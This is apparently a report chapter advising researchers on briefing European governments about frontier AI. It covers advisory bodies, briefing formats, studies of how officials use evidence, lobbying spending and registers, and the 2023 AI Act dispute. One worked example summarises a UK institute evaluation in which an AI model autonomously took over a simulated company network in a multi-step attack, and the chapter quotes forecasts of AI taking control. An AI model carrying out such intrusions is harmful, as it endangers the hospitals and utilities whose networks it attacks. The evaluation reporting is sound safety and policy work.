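An advisory body is decorative if the government would make the same decisions without it but can cite it as proof that it consulted experts. Ministers seldom intend this. A minister under pressure may announce a council, appoint well-known people with little time, and give them no staff. Officials then find it quicker to work without the council, and its members hesitate to complain because they might lose access.

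Several signs are visible from outside:

- The ministry asks for advice after it has announced its decision.
- Officials write every agenda, and meetings consist mostly of their presentations.
- The body has no staff or budget of its own.
- Its recommendations are too general for anyone to check.
- The government has not answered its last report after a year.

One of these signs may have an innocent explanation, but several together probably do not. By these standards the Scientific Panel has made a reasonable start. It has a secretariat, its members can choose some of their own work, and it has contributed to requests that companies must answer. The next things to look for are published opinions and, if the panel issues an alert, an explanation of what the AI Office did about it. The Expert Forum is harder to judge until the AI Office publishes its list of priorities. If the office has not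 published the list by the summer of 2027, the forum will look much more like a one-off event.

Before accepting a seat, a researcher should ask the secretariat for the government's last written reply to the body and talk to a former member. If the body is new, the researcher can instead ask the minister to promise a written answer to each recommendation within three months. The best time to ask is before the minister announces the members, because a refusal from a respected candidate would be awkward for the minister.

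## Preparing and giving a briefing

Researchers can also advise a government without a seat or a hearing by going directly to the office responsible for the decision. The table shows the usual ways to do this.

| Form | Best suited to | Effort | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single briefing | One decision that an office will take soon | A few days | Officials may have new questions a month later |
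| Advisory exchange | A problem that officials will work on for months | A few hours a month | Outsiders can't see who is advising the ministry |
| Secondment or fellowship | An office with no AI specialist | Six months to several years | The person has to work on the office's priorities |
| Open letter | Taking a public position before a decision | Several weeks | No chance to answer questions |

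An advisory exchange is a continuing, usually unpaid arrangement in which outside researchers answer officials' questions and comment on drafts. Such an exchange would suit the German digital ministry, for example, while it works out the permanent form of its testing institute. The two sides should put the terms on one page: who may ask questions, how quickly the researchers will answer, which drafts are confidential, who funds the researchers, and when the arrangement ends. The researchers should keep the right to publish their own work. They should tell officials which respected specialists disagree with them, because a ministry that consults only one group may not notice that group's mistakes.

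A person on secondment joins a government office for a fixed period and then returns to their employer. The European Commission's seconded national experts stay on their employer's payroll while the Commission pays them an allowance. A fellowship is similar, but an outside programme usually selects and pays the person. In 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico that a programme funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned about catastrophic AI risks, was paying for fellows in US congressional offices that worked on AI policy. Critics feared that one donor could steer the debate. A European ministry can reduce that risk by choosing the fellow itself and publishing who pays.

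Open letters are most useful just before a decision. SaferAI and other organisations wrote to Ursula von der Leyen and Henna Virkkunen shortly before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. The signatories wanted their request on record before the first decisions, so that nobody could dismiss it as criticism after the fact.

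Officials also hear the opposite argument. *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) describes a letter in which more than 200 scientists and scholars asked von der Leyen to retract claims about artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, because the claims came from technology executives with a financial interest in them. The paper also criticises Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, for saying without evidence that machines now surpass human intelligence. The letter predates the incidents of July 2026, and its criticism applies more to unsupported forecasts than to measured results. A researcher who briefs Wildberger's ministry should therefore rely on tests that someone other than the developer ran.

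### From the first email to the follow-up

A briefing is most useful when the office still has something to decide. After 8 June 2026 there was little point in telling the German government why it needed a testing institute, because the National Security Council had just decided to create one. Pralle and colleagues note that a group of researchers had proposed a design in October 2025. Since June the useful subjects have been the institute's remit, legal form and location. The simplest way to find such a subject is to ask an official which decisions due in the next three months depend on what AI models can do.

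The researcher and the official should then agree in writing on one question specific enough to inform a decision, such as "Can models now on sale attack the control software in our waterworks, and what could we do about it before summer?" A broad question like "What are the risks of AI?" would take a day to answer and lead to no decision. The researcher should also ask who will attend, how much they know about AI, and whether they can forward the note to other ministries.

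A two-page briefing is enough for most questions. An official can read it on the way to the meeting, and a minister's adviser may read nothing longer. The first sentence should answer the question. The evidence and its limits come next, followed by what the office could do. Sources and technical details can go in an annex. Many countries let the public request government documents, so the researcher should write every sentence as if a journalist or a developer might read it.

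Each important claim needs a date and a level of confidence. Words such as "likely" mean different things to different readers, so it helps to define them. British intelligence analysts use a scale on which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 75%. A number can make a claim look more precise than the evidence supports, so a researcher who has no basis for a probability should describe what is known and what evidence would settle the question.

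Ideally, two people give the briefing. A technical expert can explain how a test worked and whether a different result was possible. Someone who knows the country can say which hospitals run the affected software and which agency is allowed to give them orders. Without the second person, the officials may accept every technical claim and still not know what to do next. Neither person should work for a company that sells the solution.

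A briefing should recommend things that the office receiving it can do. CFG's *AI Preparedness* has a useful format for this, marking each of its twenty policy options with who could carry it out, how urgent it is, how likely politicians are to accept it and how hard it would be to implement. It rates the first option, a single EU framework for capital markets, as very urgent, politically difficult and hard to implement, and lists both the Commission and the member states as responsible, so an official in a cyber agency can see immediately that it is not a job for that agency.

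CFG also assessed its options against five possible futures, including one in which AI progress reaches a plateau and one in which AI systems automate their own development. An official can therefore support an option without accepting any particular forecast. CFG warns governments against picking single options because it designed them to work together. That advice is reasonable for a national strategy, but the presenter of a briefing has to choose among them because no single office can carry out all twenty.

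In a half-hour meeting, ten minutes of presentation leaves time for the officials' questions, which often reveal what is holding up a decision. If nobody knows an answer, the researcher should say so and promise one by a specific date. It also helps to ask at the end who will take the next step and when.

The follow-up can be a short email the same day with the promised answers and the next date. Offices often don't reply. Ireland's human rights commission (IHREC) wrote to the enterprise ministry on 17 April 2026, asking for fundamental rights to be part of the programme of an international AI summit in October. By mid-June it had received no answer, according to its second letter, *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026). A ministry can leave even a public body waiting for two months, so a small research group should not read much into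 silence. It should write again after about two weeks and mention any approaching deadline.

### A briefing note on a simulated attack

Suppose a national cyber agency has to decide in January 2027 whether to require hospitals and utilities to install urgent security patches faster. It asks researchers how well AI models can attack an organisation's network without human help.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which the UK's AISI published in April 2026, reports how well AI models could attack a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from the first reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all attempts, while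 the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In May, the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It was also the first model to complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

The researchers could give the agency this paragraph:

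> AI models can now carry out a long attack on a weakly defended network without human help. In May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a version of Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, an attack that would take a person about 20 hours. An earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April. Nobody was defending the network, so the test does not show whether the model could take over a well-defended one. We have high confidence that models have this ability and low confidence about how often they would succeed against a particular hospital or utility. We last checked for newer results on [date].

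The note would then list measures within the agency's powers. The agency could shorten the repair deadline for systems that anyone can reach from the internet, starting with the hospitals that have the staff to meet it. It could also run an exercise at one hospital to find out how long urgent repairs take. If the agency doesn't already know, the researchers should recommend running the exercise first, so that it doesn't set a deadline hospitals can't meet.

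#### What the result does not show

The institute tested one simulated network, so the result does not mean that AI can break into 60% of companies. The institute's own conclusion covered only small, weakly defended networks that an attacker has already entered, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm in a real company.

Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model cannot reliably attack hardened networks on its own. This does not prove that such networks are safe, because the simulation had no active defenders and so could not show whether the model would succeed or fail against them. A ministry can accurately call the model's performance against active defenders "untested".

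The result also doesn't prove that the newer version was twice as good. With only ten attempts each, two versions that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least this much in about 26% of comparisons. The newer version's success in the second simulation makes it more likely that the progress is real, but the note should report the number of attempts and avoid the word "doubled".

The test also provides little evidence of how likely an attack is, which depends on who can use the model, whether the developer's safeguards hold, and what attackers want. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos, including the sceptics' case. Sceptics point out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. This is a good argument against predicting an immediate disaster,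 but a weaker one against faster repairs, because attackers may need time to adopt a new tool and safeguards may have stopped some of them.

#### How an old figure misleads

If the agency had reused its April note in January, officials would have read that the best model fails in 7 of 10 attempts and that no model can complete the second simulation. Both statements were out of date within about a month. An official relying on the note might conclude that the agency could wait another year before changing the repair deadline.

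The May figures are old too, because Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5, which Epoch AI says improves modestly on cyber benchmarks. By January, the researchers should treat the May result as a minimum and look for a newer result on the same simulation before they send the note. Old figures can also exaggerate a danger, for instance if they measure how easily users got round safeguards that the developer has since strengthened.

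Researchers can put an expiry date on a note. A single line, such as "Please do not use these figures after March 2027 without asking us", is enough, and it gives the official a reason to get in touch again.

### Experiments on informing policymakers

Three studies from outside Europe measured whether policymakers use research when someone brings it to them. None was about AI.

Hjort, Moreira, Rao and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments involving 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, many mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and they changed their beliefs when they saw the findings. They valued studies with large samples more than those with small ones, but on average did not care whether a study came from a rich or a developing country.

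The second experiment was closer to a briefing. The team invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on research about reminder letters to taxpayers, which are a cheap way to collect more tax on time. More than a year later, the team asked the municipalities whether they were sending the letters. Informing a mayor had raised the probability that the municipality sent them by 10 percentage points, or about a third.

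Ten percentage points is a large effect for a single meeting, but the policy was unusually easy to adopt. A mayor could order the letters without asking another government, the cost was small, and experiments had already shown that the letters work. A ministry that wants to found a testing institute needs money, specialists and the agreement of other ministries, and nobody has run an experiment on whether such institutes prevent harm. The Brazilian result applies best to small measures that one agency controls, such as a shorter repair deadline or a new item in a warning bulletin.

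*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley, Scott, Long and colleagues, 2021) tested a longer relationship between researchers and legislators' offices. The study involved about a hundred US congressional offices and more than 200 researchers, focused on child and family policy, and randomly selected which offices and researchers would take part in a programme. Programme staff asked the selected offices what they needed to know, trained the selected researchers to answer quickly, and brought the two together. Afterwards, these offices said they found research more valuable for understanding issues than the control group did, and their legislators introduced about 23% more bills that used research evidence than those in the control group.

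The experiment supports beginning an advisory exchange with officials' questions, but its measure of success has limits. A bill can refer to research and still be bad, and Congress passes only a small share of the bills its members introduce. Members of Congress can also introduce bills whenever they like, while in the EU only the Commission can normally propose a law. The equivalent for a European ministry would be a change to its drafting comments or its instructions to negotiators, which outsiders rarely see.

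*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) examines what 30 US cities did with the results of 73 randomised trials. The trials, run with a team of behavioural scientists, mostly tested better wording or design for letters and other messages to residents. Although the cities had helped to run the trials, they later adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases.

The strength of the evidence did not strongly predict adoption. The biggest difference was whether the trial had changed a message the city already sent or introduced a new one. Cities adopted the new version 67% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. The researchers attribute this mainly to organisational inertia: staff keep using an improved letter because they were going to send a letter anyway, while someone has to take responsibility for a new one each year.

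Nobody randomly decided which trials would use existing messages, so this comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, but the gap is large enough to take seriously. It suggests attaching requests about frontier AI to something an agency already does. For example, a cyber agency that runs a yearly exercise with power companies could add an attack by AI agents to the next one. A separate annual AI exercise might be better, but it would need new staff time every year and would be easier to cancel.

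Together, the studies suggest that some officials will listen and a few will act on a simple proposal. They offer much less guidance on requests that need action from several ministries, or on risks where the evidence is laboratory tests and a few incidents.

### Geoffrey Hinton in Dublin

Geoffrey Hinton briefed the 27 EU leaders on 13 November 2026, and few briefings have reached such a senior audience. According to McCurry, in *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, Ireland's prime minister, Micheál Martin, said Hinton had argued strongly for global governance and regulation of AI, and had made clear that he was "a scientist, not a policy expert". Von der Leyen said he had set out the "enormous risks" of "runaway AI" and had called on Europe to start the work on global governance.

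The two leaders drew different practical lessons. Martin concluded that governments need to get involved while developers are designing AI. Von der Leyen recalled a comparison with medicines, which companies must test thoroughly before anyone can take them. Her lesson is closer to a policy because it implies tests before release, which the AI Act does not clearly cover. But neither leader mentioned a decision that the 27 governments had to take, or a date.

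The leaders also gave the session limited attention. Latvia's prime minister, Andris Kulbergs, said on arrival that there were "much more important things", meaning the choice of a negotiator for peace talks on Ukraine, according to Antena 3's Romanian summary of Politico's reporting. Latvia had signed the Call for Control at its launch seven weeks earlier. The leaders discussed AI's threat to humanity and its economic benefits, but soon turned to Ukraine. A senior European official admitted that they would not pretend to be AI experts.

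Press reports of Hinton's forecasts show why a briefing should state who made each forecast and when. Antena 3 reports that he puts the risk of AI causing human extinction in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale” avertizează*, which draws on The Telegraph, attributes to him in its headline a warning that AI could take control of the world within three years. The article attributes that forecast to Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who also saw a significant risk within six to twelve months. Hinton said he used to speak of the next ten years, but that he had since heard Christiano say it could happen within 18 months and would tell the leaders this.

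A minister's adviser who read both articles would find at least four time frames and might well distrust all of them. A written note could prevent this by listing who made each estimate, when, what exactly it was about, and how much other specialists disagree. The estimates are personal judgements, unlike the UK institute's count of successful attacks, and officials should be able to tell the two apart.

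Arthur Mensch of Mistral gave the leaders a simpler message, that Europe had the technology and talent but needed speed, funding and close coordination between member states, according to an account his staff gave to AFP (carried by Boursorama). Mensch probably did not have to persuade Emmanuel Macron, who had promoted AI investment since at least 2025. Jim Snabe was also in place to continue the economic discussion. Von der Leyen had appointed him special envoy for industrial AI earlier in the year, and The Brussels Times reports that his first results were due two weeks after the summit. No account of the meeting names anyone assigned to turn Hinton's warning into proposals.

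A famous scientist can put a subject before leaders who would otherwise not discuss it. This is useful, particularly because the leaders have agreed to discuss AI again in February. The session might have achieved more if someone had linked it to the Estonian and Finnish request for a common response to AI incidents. After Hinton described the danger, an official from either country could have asked the other countries' leaders to support a specific arrangement.

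### Organisations that brief governments

Most advisory work leaves little public record, so the best-documented activities of these organisations are letters, reports and proposals. Information about their private briefings comes mainly from the organisations themselves.

**France.** The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) works on research, training and policy in Paris. With The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, it launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including several Nobel laureates. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 which uses and behaviours of AI should never be allowed. The deadline made it easy to check whether governments had met the request, whereas the Call for Control, a year later, set no thresholds.

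SaferAI, also in France, publishes ratings of how well AI companies manage risks. An official can use these ratings to prepare questions for a developer, even after a change of minister. In its letter to the Commission on enforcement, SaferAI made the general argument that the credibility of the rules depends on using penalties where appropriate. Touzet gave more practical advice in comments to Soares, on where the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff.

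**Germany.** KIRA, a Berlin think tank, put its 2025 proposal for a government-owned testing institute in the German lobby register, where anyone can compare it with later decisions. KIRA's founder, Daniel Privitera, was a lead writer of the first International AI Safety Report. His role on the report gives officials some independent evidence of KIRA's technical knowledge, but not of its influence on the government.

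**Brussels.** Pour Demain, a think tank with Swiss origins, follows the EU's rules on general-purpose AI. Jimmy Farrell, who works there, helped write an introduction to the Code of Practice for the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu. Such explanations can be as useful to a small ministry as a recommendation, because a single official may have to follow the whole AI Act. The Centre for Future Generations mostly publishes longer reports, such as *AI Preparedness*. A researcher briefing a national agency can take one option from such a report, recheck the facts and add the national costs.

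These organisations also differ in what they want. CFG recommends safety research, new computing infrastructure and a jointly run European laboratory, while CeSIA's campaign focused on prohibitions. A ministry that hears from several of them should ask each where it disagrees with the others.

#### ControlAI in the United Kingdom

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has published more about its briefings than most similar groups. Leticia García Martínez (2025), who worked there, reported in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she had briefed more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025, and that very few were up to date on AI risk. ControlAI said that by December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had supported its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems.

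These figures are self-reported and have no comparison group. Politicians who agreed to meet may have been more worried about AI than their colleagues, and some of those who signed might have done so after just reading a newspaper article. The number of signatures still shows that a small organisation can get meetings with many legislators and that a good share of them will take a public position.

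ControlAI asks politicians for public support, which ministry officials usually can't give. Its method would therefore suit a cyber agency less well than the Danish or Finnish parliament, where committee members can influence the government's position in Brussels. A campaigner who meets both politicians and officials should ask only the politicians for public support, because an official who gets a technical answer one day and a request to endorse a campaign the next may stop asking questions.

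## Industry lobbying, disclosure and proof of influence

Companies also brief governments, and they spend far more on it than safety organisations do. The best documented case of outsiders changing national positions on frontier AI is from November and December 2023, when EU negotiators argued over rules for foundation models (now called general-purpose models). Two start-ups, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, wanted lighter rules, and their governments put the whole AI Act at risk over the issue.

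### The dispute over foundation models

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use and barely addressed models that could serve almost any purpose. After ChatGPT's success, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to give developers of foundation models specific duties. Reuters' *Draft EU artificial intelligence rules could hurt Europe* (2023) describes an open letter from the same month, in which more than 160 executives from companies such as Renault and Meta said the law would harm Europe's competitiveness. One of the letter's initiators was Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until 2022 and was by then a founding adviser of Mistral.

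By October the Council was considering tiered duties, with the strictest for the most capable models, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by the lobbying monitor Corporate Europe Observatory. Then, at a Council working group meeting on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed any rules for foundation models. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early (Tech Policy Press, *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*). Kai Zenner, adviser to MEP Axel Voss, said that as he left the room he would have put the law's chances at 0% to 10% (IAPP, *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*).

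The three governments set out their alternative in a non-paper, an informal document that states circulate to influence a negotiation. Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), dated 18 November, proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card describing its model's capabilities, limits and security test results. Breaches would carry no penalty at first. Penalties could follow only if developers repeatedly failed to correct breaches during an observation period, and after an impact assessment.

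The governments argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. This argument is reasonable for a translation tool but weak for a model that can find software flaws, because a hospital that builds on such a model cannot inspect it properly or repair it. Voss also pointed out that even self-regulation would need minimum standards for transparency, cybersecurity and information, which Parliament was asking for (Meyer, 2023, *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*).

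#### The letters against the three governments

Atomium, a European organisation for science, media and democracy, wrote to Emmanuel Macron, Giorgia Meloni and Olaf Scholz on 26 November. Atomium (2023) argued that if every company or sector wrote its own rules, the resulting patchwork would cost more to supervise and comply with. German AI experts wrote to their own government two days later. Amnesty International urged the French, Italian and German governments not to give in to the technology industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) answered the claim that no other product is regulated at the level of the model by noting that companies such as OpenAI already sell access to their models.

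Researchers were not unanimous. In an earlier letter to Parliament, LAION, which develops open AI datasets and models, joined other research institutions and companies in warning that rules for foundation models could stifle open-source work, which they considered essential for making AI safe.

The letters probably had little effect on the content of the compromise. According to Meyer, by 27 November the Commission had already drafted a text requiring developers of particularly powerful models to document them and accept official monitoring. The letters may have made it more embarrassing for the three governments to hold out, but there is no direct evidence of this. Macron publicly criticised the final agreement within days.

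#### How close the three came to a veto

In 2023 Germany had about 19% of the EU's population, France 15% and Italy 13%. Together they had far more than the 35% that a blocking minority needs, but they also needed a fourth state, and even Malta would have been enough. If Italy had changed its mind, France and Germany would have had about 34% and would have needed at least two more states with slightly more than 1% between them.

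The timetable also helped the three governments, because Parliament faced elections in June 2024 and a delay of a few months could have left the law to a new Parliament and a new Commission. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after a session of about 36 hours. Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, announced at the end of January that his government would accept it, and the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text on 2 February 2024.

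#### What the three governments obtained

| The non-paper asked for | The AI Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| No separate tier for the most capable models | Stricter duties for models with systemic risk |
| Codes of conduct instead of untested legal norms | Binding duties, with a Code of Practice as one way to comply |
| Model cards | Technical documentation |
| No penalties at first | Fines of up to 3% of turnover, but only from August 2026, a year after the duties began |
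| A governance body to write guidelines and check model cards | The AI Office, with much wider powers |

The three governments lost on the two points that matter most for frontier AI, the separate tier and binding duties. They had more success weakening the rules for developers outside that tier. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) says that the deal removed most of the obligations Parliament had proposed, including checks on fundamental rights, and that only GPT-4 met the computing threshold for the strict tier at the time. Mistral's Arthur Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable for us".

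### Access since 2023

Most recorded meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 held by senior Commission officials that year, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Its later article gives industry's share as 78%, perhaps because the first count ended in the autumn. Members of the European Parliament had reported 277 meetings on AI by October, two-thirds of them with industry.

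The digital industry's yearly lobbying budget in Brussels grew from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Meta spent €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each (Kroet, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, 2025). In the first half of 2025, large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament (Marinescu, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*, 2025). They lobbied on AI more than on any other subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

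All these figures come from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, which campaign for stricter lobbying rules but work from public registers. The totals cover lobbying on every digital law, not only the AI Act, and exclude lobbying in national capitals. The €73 million figure that the two groups published in 2026 covers only the largest technology companies, so it does not mean that spending has halved. *Tech giants top lobbying spending* (Pisonero Hernández, 2026) dates that sum to 2026, while *Large companies spent over €380 million on EU lobbying in 2025* (The Brussels Times, 2026) dates the report's spending to 2025, which is more likely because the report was published partway through 2026.

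Safety organisations lobby on a much smaller scale. The Berlin think tank Kira spent between €110,001 and €120,000 on lobbying in 2025 and employed the equivalent of 2.25 full-time lobbying staff, according to its entry in the German lobby register (Bundestag's *Kira* (2026)). It had spent between €40,001 and €50,000 the year before (Bundestag's *Kira* (2025)). Meta's lobbying budget in Brussels was more than 80 times as large as Kira's 2025 spending.

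The Future of Life Institute is much richer, with about €38.5 million in donations in 2025, but its entry in the same register, Bundestag's *Future of Life Institute* (2026), lists zero spending on lobbying in Germany. In Brussels it spent about €447,000 in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend* (2026). That site checks facts automatically, so the figure is worth confirming in the EU register.

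#### Former officials

Former officials know who makes decisions and how to reach them. In 2022, as a French minister, Cédric O called for more regulation of AI. After he left the government, France's transparency authority (HATVP) barred him from lobbying his former colleagues there or owning shares in technology companies, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. The group says he still became Mistral's main lobbyist and held shares in the company, though it cites no ruling that he broke the restrictions.

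Safety organisations hire from government too. One of Kira's three registered lobbyists worked for a member of the Bundestag until December 2022. A former parliamentary researcher has far less influence than a former minister, but an official should know if a lobbyist has held either job.

### The argument about philanthropic money

Most safety organisations depend on donations, and critics say this lets a few rich donors decide which risks governments worry about. The Future of Life Institute got over 99% of its 2025 donations from the Lightcone Foundation, and Kira got roughly two-thirds of its total from its largest donor, the GTR Foundation. Donors can have an effect without dictating any conclusions. If foundations pay for ten specialists in loss of control and none in welfare fraud algorithms, ministries will hear more about loss of control.

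Some critics go further and say that talk of extreme risks helps AI companies. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in 2023 that the focus on existential risk gave large developers political access and distracted from harms that AI was already causing. Groups that warn of extreme risks can also have personal ties to the companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021.

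Safety organisations can reply that their donors have no product to sell and that without donations almost nobody outside the companies would do the work. They can also point out that in 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Kira asked for binding duties for developers, as Amnesty did, while Google and Microsoft were trying to narrow those duties. This is strong evidence against the distraction argument, at least for that dispute.

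The argument about attention is harder to answer, because donors do influence which questions specialists work on. But a donor's interests do not make a test result false. A ministry can check claims about cyber attacks against the work of the UK's state-funded institute, and it can pay for its own advice on subjects that foundations neglect. It has less protection against forecasts, because nobody can check them in advance, so it should compare forecasts from people with different funders.

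### Lobbying registers

A researcher can legally count as a lobbyist without being paid by a company. The table summarises the main rules, whose thresholds sometimes change. Germany, for instance, required more information from March 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Informationen zur Vorbereitung der Migration des Registereintrags auf die neue Gesetzeslage 2024* (2023).

| Register | Who must register | What counts as lobbying |
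|---|---|---|
| Germany | Anyone who lobbies regularly, on a long-term basis or for clients, or who makes more than 30 contacts in three months | Contacts meant to influence the Bundestag or the federal government, down to heads of unit in ministries |
| France | Organisations and self-employed people for whom lobbying is a main activity, or who make at least ten contacts in twelve months | Contacts that the lobbyist initiates to influence a public decision, such as a law |
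| Ireland | Advocacy bodies with at least one employee, employers with more than ten, and paid lobbyists | Communication with ministers, members of parliament, special advisers or senior civil servants about policy, law or public funding |
| EU | Organisations and self-employed people who want access that depends on registration, such as meetings with Commissioners or Commission managers | Activities meant to influence EU policy, law or decisions |

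Answering an official's question is usually less likely to count as lobbying than making a request. Germany exempts replies to direct requests for facts or expertise, Ireland exempts factual information that an official asked for, and France counts only contacts that the lobbyist initiates. Lobbying register rules can therefore come to cover an advisory exchange that was exempt when it began. For example, a researcher who explains a test because the German digital ministry asked is not lobbying, but probably would be if they then sent the ministry a proposed amendment every month.

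In Ireland, a charity with two employees that asks a minister to fund a testing team must register, and must report its lobbying three times a year. A Brussels think tank that talks only to permanent representations may not need to register with the EU, because the EU register covers them only where their governments have chosen to apply it. Researchers who are unsure can ask the office that runs the register, and voluntary registration requires little besides time.

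Kira's entry in the German lobby register lists its donors, lobbyists and spending, the laws it wants to influence, and the papers it has sent, with dates and recipients. But registers depend on what organisations declare, so a reported zero does not prove that no lobbying took place. The Future of Life Institute's entry reports no money or staff for German lobbying, yet it names three lobbyists and describes direct meetings with members of the Bundestag. The institute may have counted such occasional work as negligible.

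#### Conflicts of interest

Registers do not cover every interest an official would want to know about. A researcher should mention any shares in AI companies, free access to unreleased models, contracts with a developer and job offers under discussion, ideally in the first email, before the official has relied on the advice.

An organisation's name may also hide who is behind it. Germany's AI industry association lobbies through its own staff and through a wholly owned charitable company, the Akademie für Künstliche Intelligenz, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesverband der Unternehmen der Künstlichen Intelligenz in Deutschland e.V* (2026). The association declares this openly, but an official who met only the academy might think the advice came from an independent educational body.

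### How to test a claim of influence

Advisers seldom have a comparison group like the one in the experiment with Brazilian mayors, since there is only one German government. They can instead check whether the dates and details fit their claim of influence better than they fit other explanations. Kira's campaign for a German testing institute is a good example because many of its dates are public.

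The office's position should be recorded beforehand, with a quote from a document or a named official, since memories change once a decision becomes popular. In March 2025, Fox and Leicht complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that only Germany and Italy were still missing from the international network of institutes. Both worked for Kira, so a government statement from the same month would be a better baseline.

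Dating each contact helps test a claim of influence, because the contact must come before the decision. Kira sent their article to the chancellery, the foreign office and the ministries for digital affairs and the economy on 17 March 2025, almost 15 months before the National Security Council decided to create the institute. The article did come first, but the gap is so long that many other things could have led to the decision.

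**Distinctive wording or measures are better evidence of influence than a general idea.** Almost anyone might have suggested an institute, but Kira also asked for a company owned by the federal government, an exemption from the pay limit and eventual access to classified material. The institute that opened in August 2026 is a joint project of two existing agencies, so the government has not yet adopted Kira's distinctive proposals.

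To learn whether advice influenced a decision, researchers can ask officials which papers they had in front of them and what they would have done without the advice. This is better than asking whether the advice was useful, because officials tend to be polite to people they expect to meet again. Someone who has left the ministry may answer more frankly.

Testing whether one group's lobbying led to Germany's decision to create an AI safety institute means considering several rival causes. dpa-AFX reports that the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, cited Claude Mythos as a model the institute should test and the UK institute as an example to follow. Pralle and colleagues describe the decision as carrying out a commitment Germany made in Seoul in 2024. Bitkom was also asking for an institute. The AI industry association entered its request in the lobby register on 29 June 2026, three weeks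 after the decision (Bundestag's *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026)). That entry cannot have influenced the decision, though the association may have made the same request earlier.

Kira may have familiarized officials with the idea before Mythos made it urgent. The public record does not show more than that, and Kira does not claim more in its register entry. If the government turns the institute into a federal company with special pay rules, the case for Kira's influence will be stronger, but Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues, could make much the same claim.

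### Did Mistral and Aleph Alpha tip the scales?

Corporate Europe Observatory makes a much stronger claim about the 2023 dispute. It says that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales" and that the two companies, together with large American ones, undermined the AI Act.

The governments' positions did change. The Council had agreed in late 2022 that some high-risk requirements should apply to general-purpose systems, and a year later it was discussing tiered rules, so the governments' objections in November 2023 surprised the other negotiators. Germany's position changed more sharply than that of France, which had already called Parliament's proposals too strict.

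The companies met officials at a time when they could have influenced policy. Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with German ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Scholz, between June and November 2023. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended a retreat with the whole cabinet in August. Mistral's representatives met the Commission's Roberto Viola about two months after the company was founded. They also had dinner with Macron.

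The similar wording is weaker evidence of influence. Aleph Alpha's papers said the law should regulate applications, not models, and the non-paper says nearly the same. But Microsoft had made this argument to the Commission in March 2023, and OpenAI had made it before releasing ChatGPT. The idea also follows easily from the Commission's 2021 proposal. An earlier company paper that proposed model cards with no penalties at first would be a better match. The non-paper's rejection of two tiers more closely resembles a letter from the German and French industry associations, which Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported one day before the non-paper's date.

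In the evidence Corporate Europe Observatory presents, no official from the three governments confirms the claim on the record. The most striking testimony comes from Stanislas Polu, founder of another French start-up, Dust, who also attended the dinner. He wrote that he had said something one week and seen a policy based on it announced at the highest level of the state the next. He did not say which policy, and he had an interest in seeming influential.

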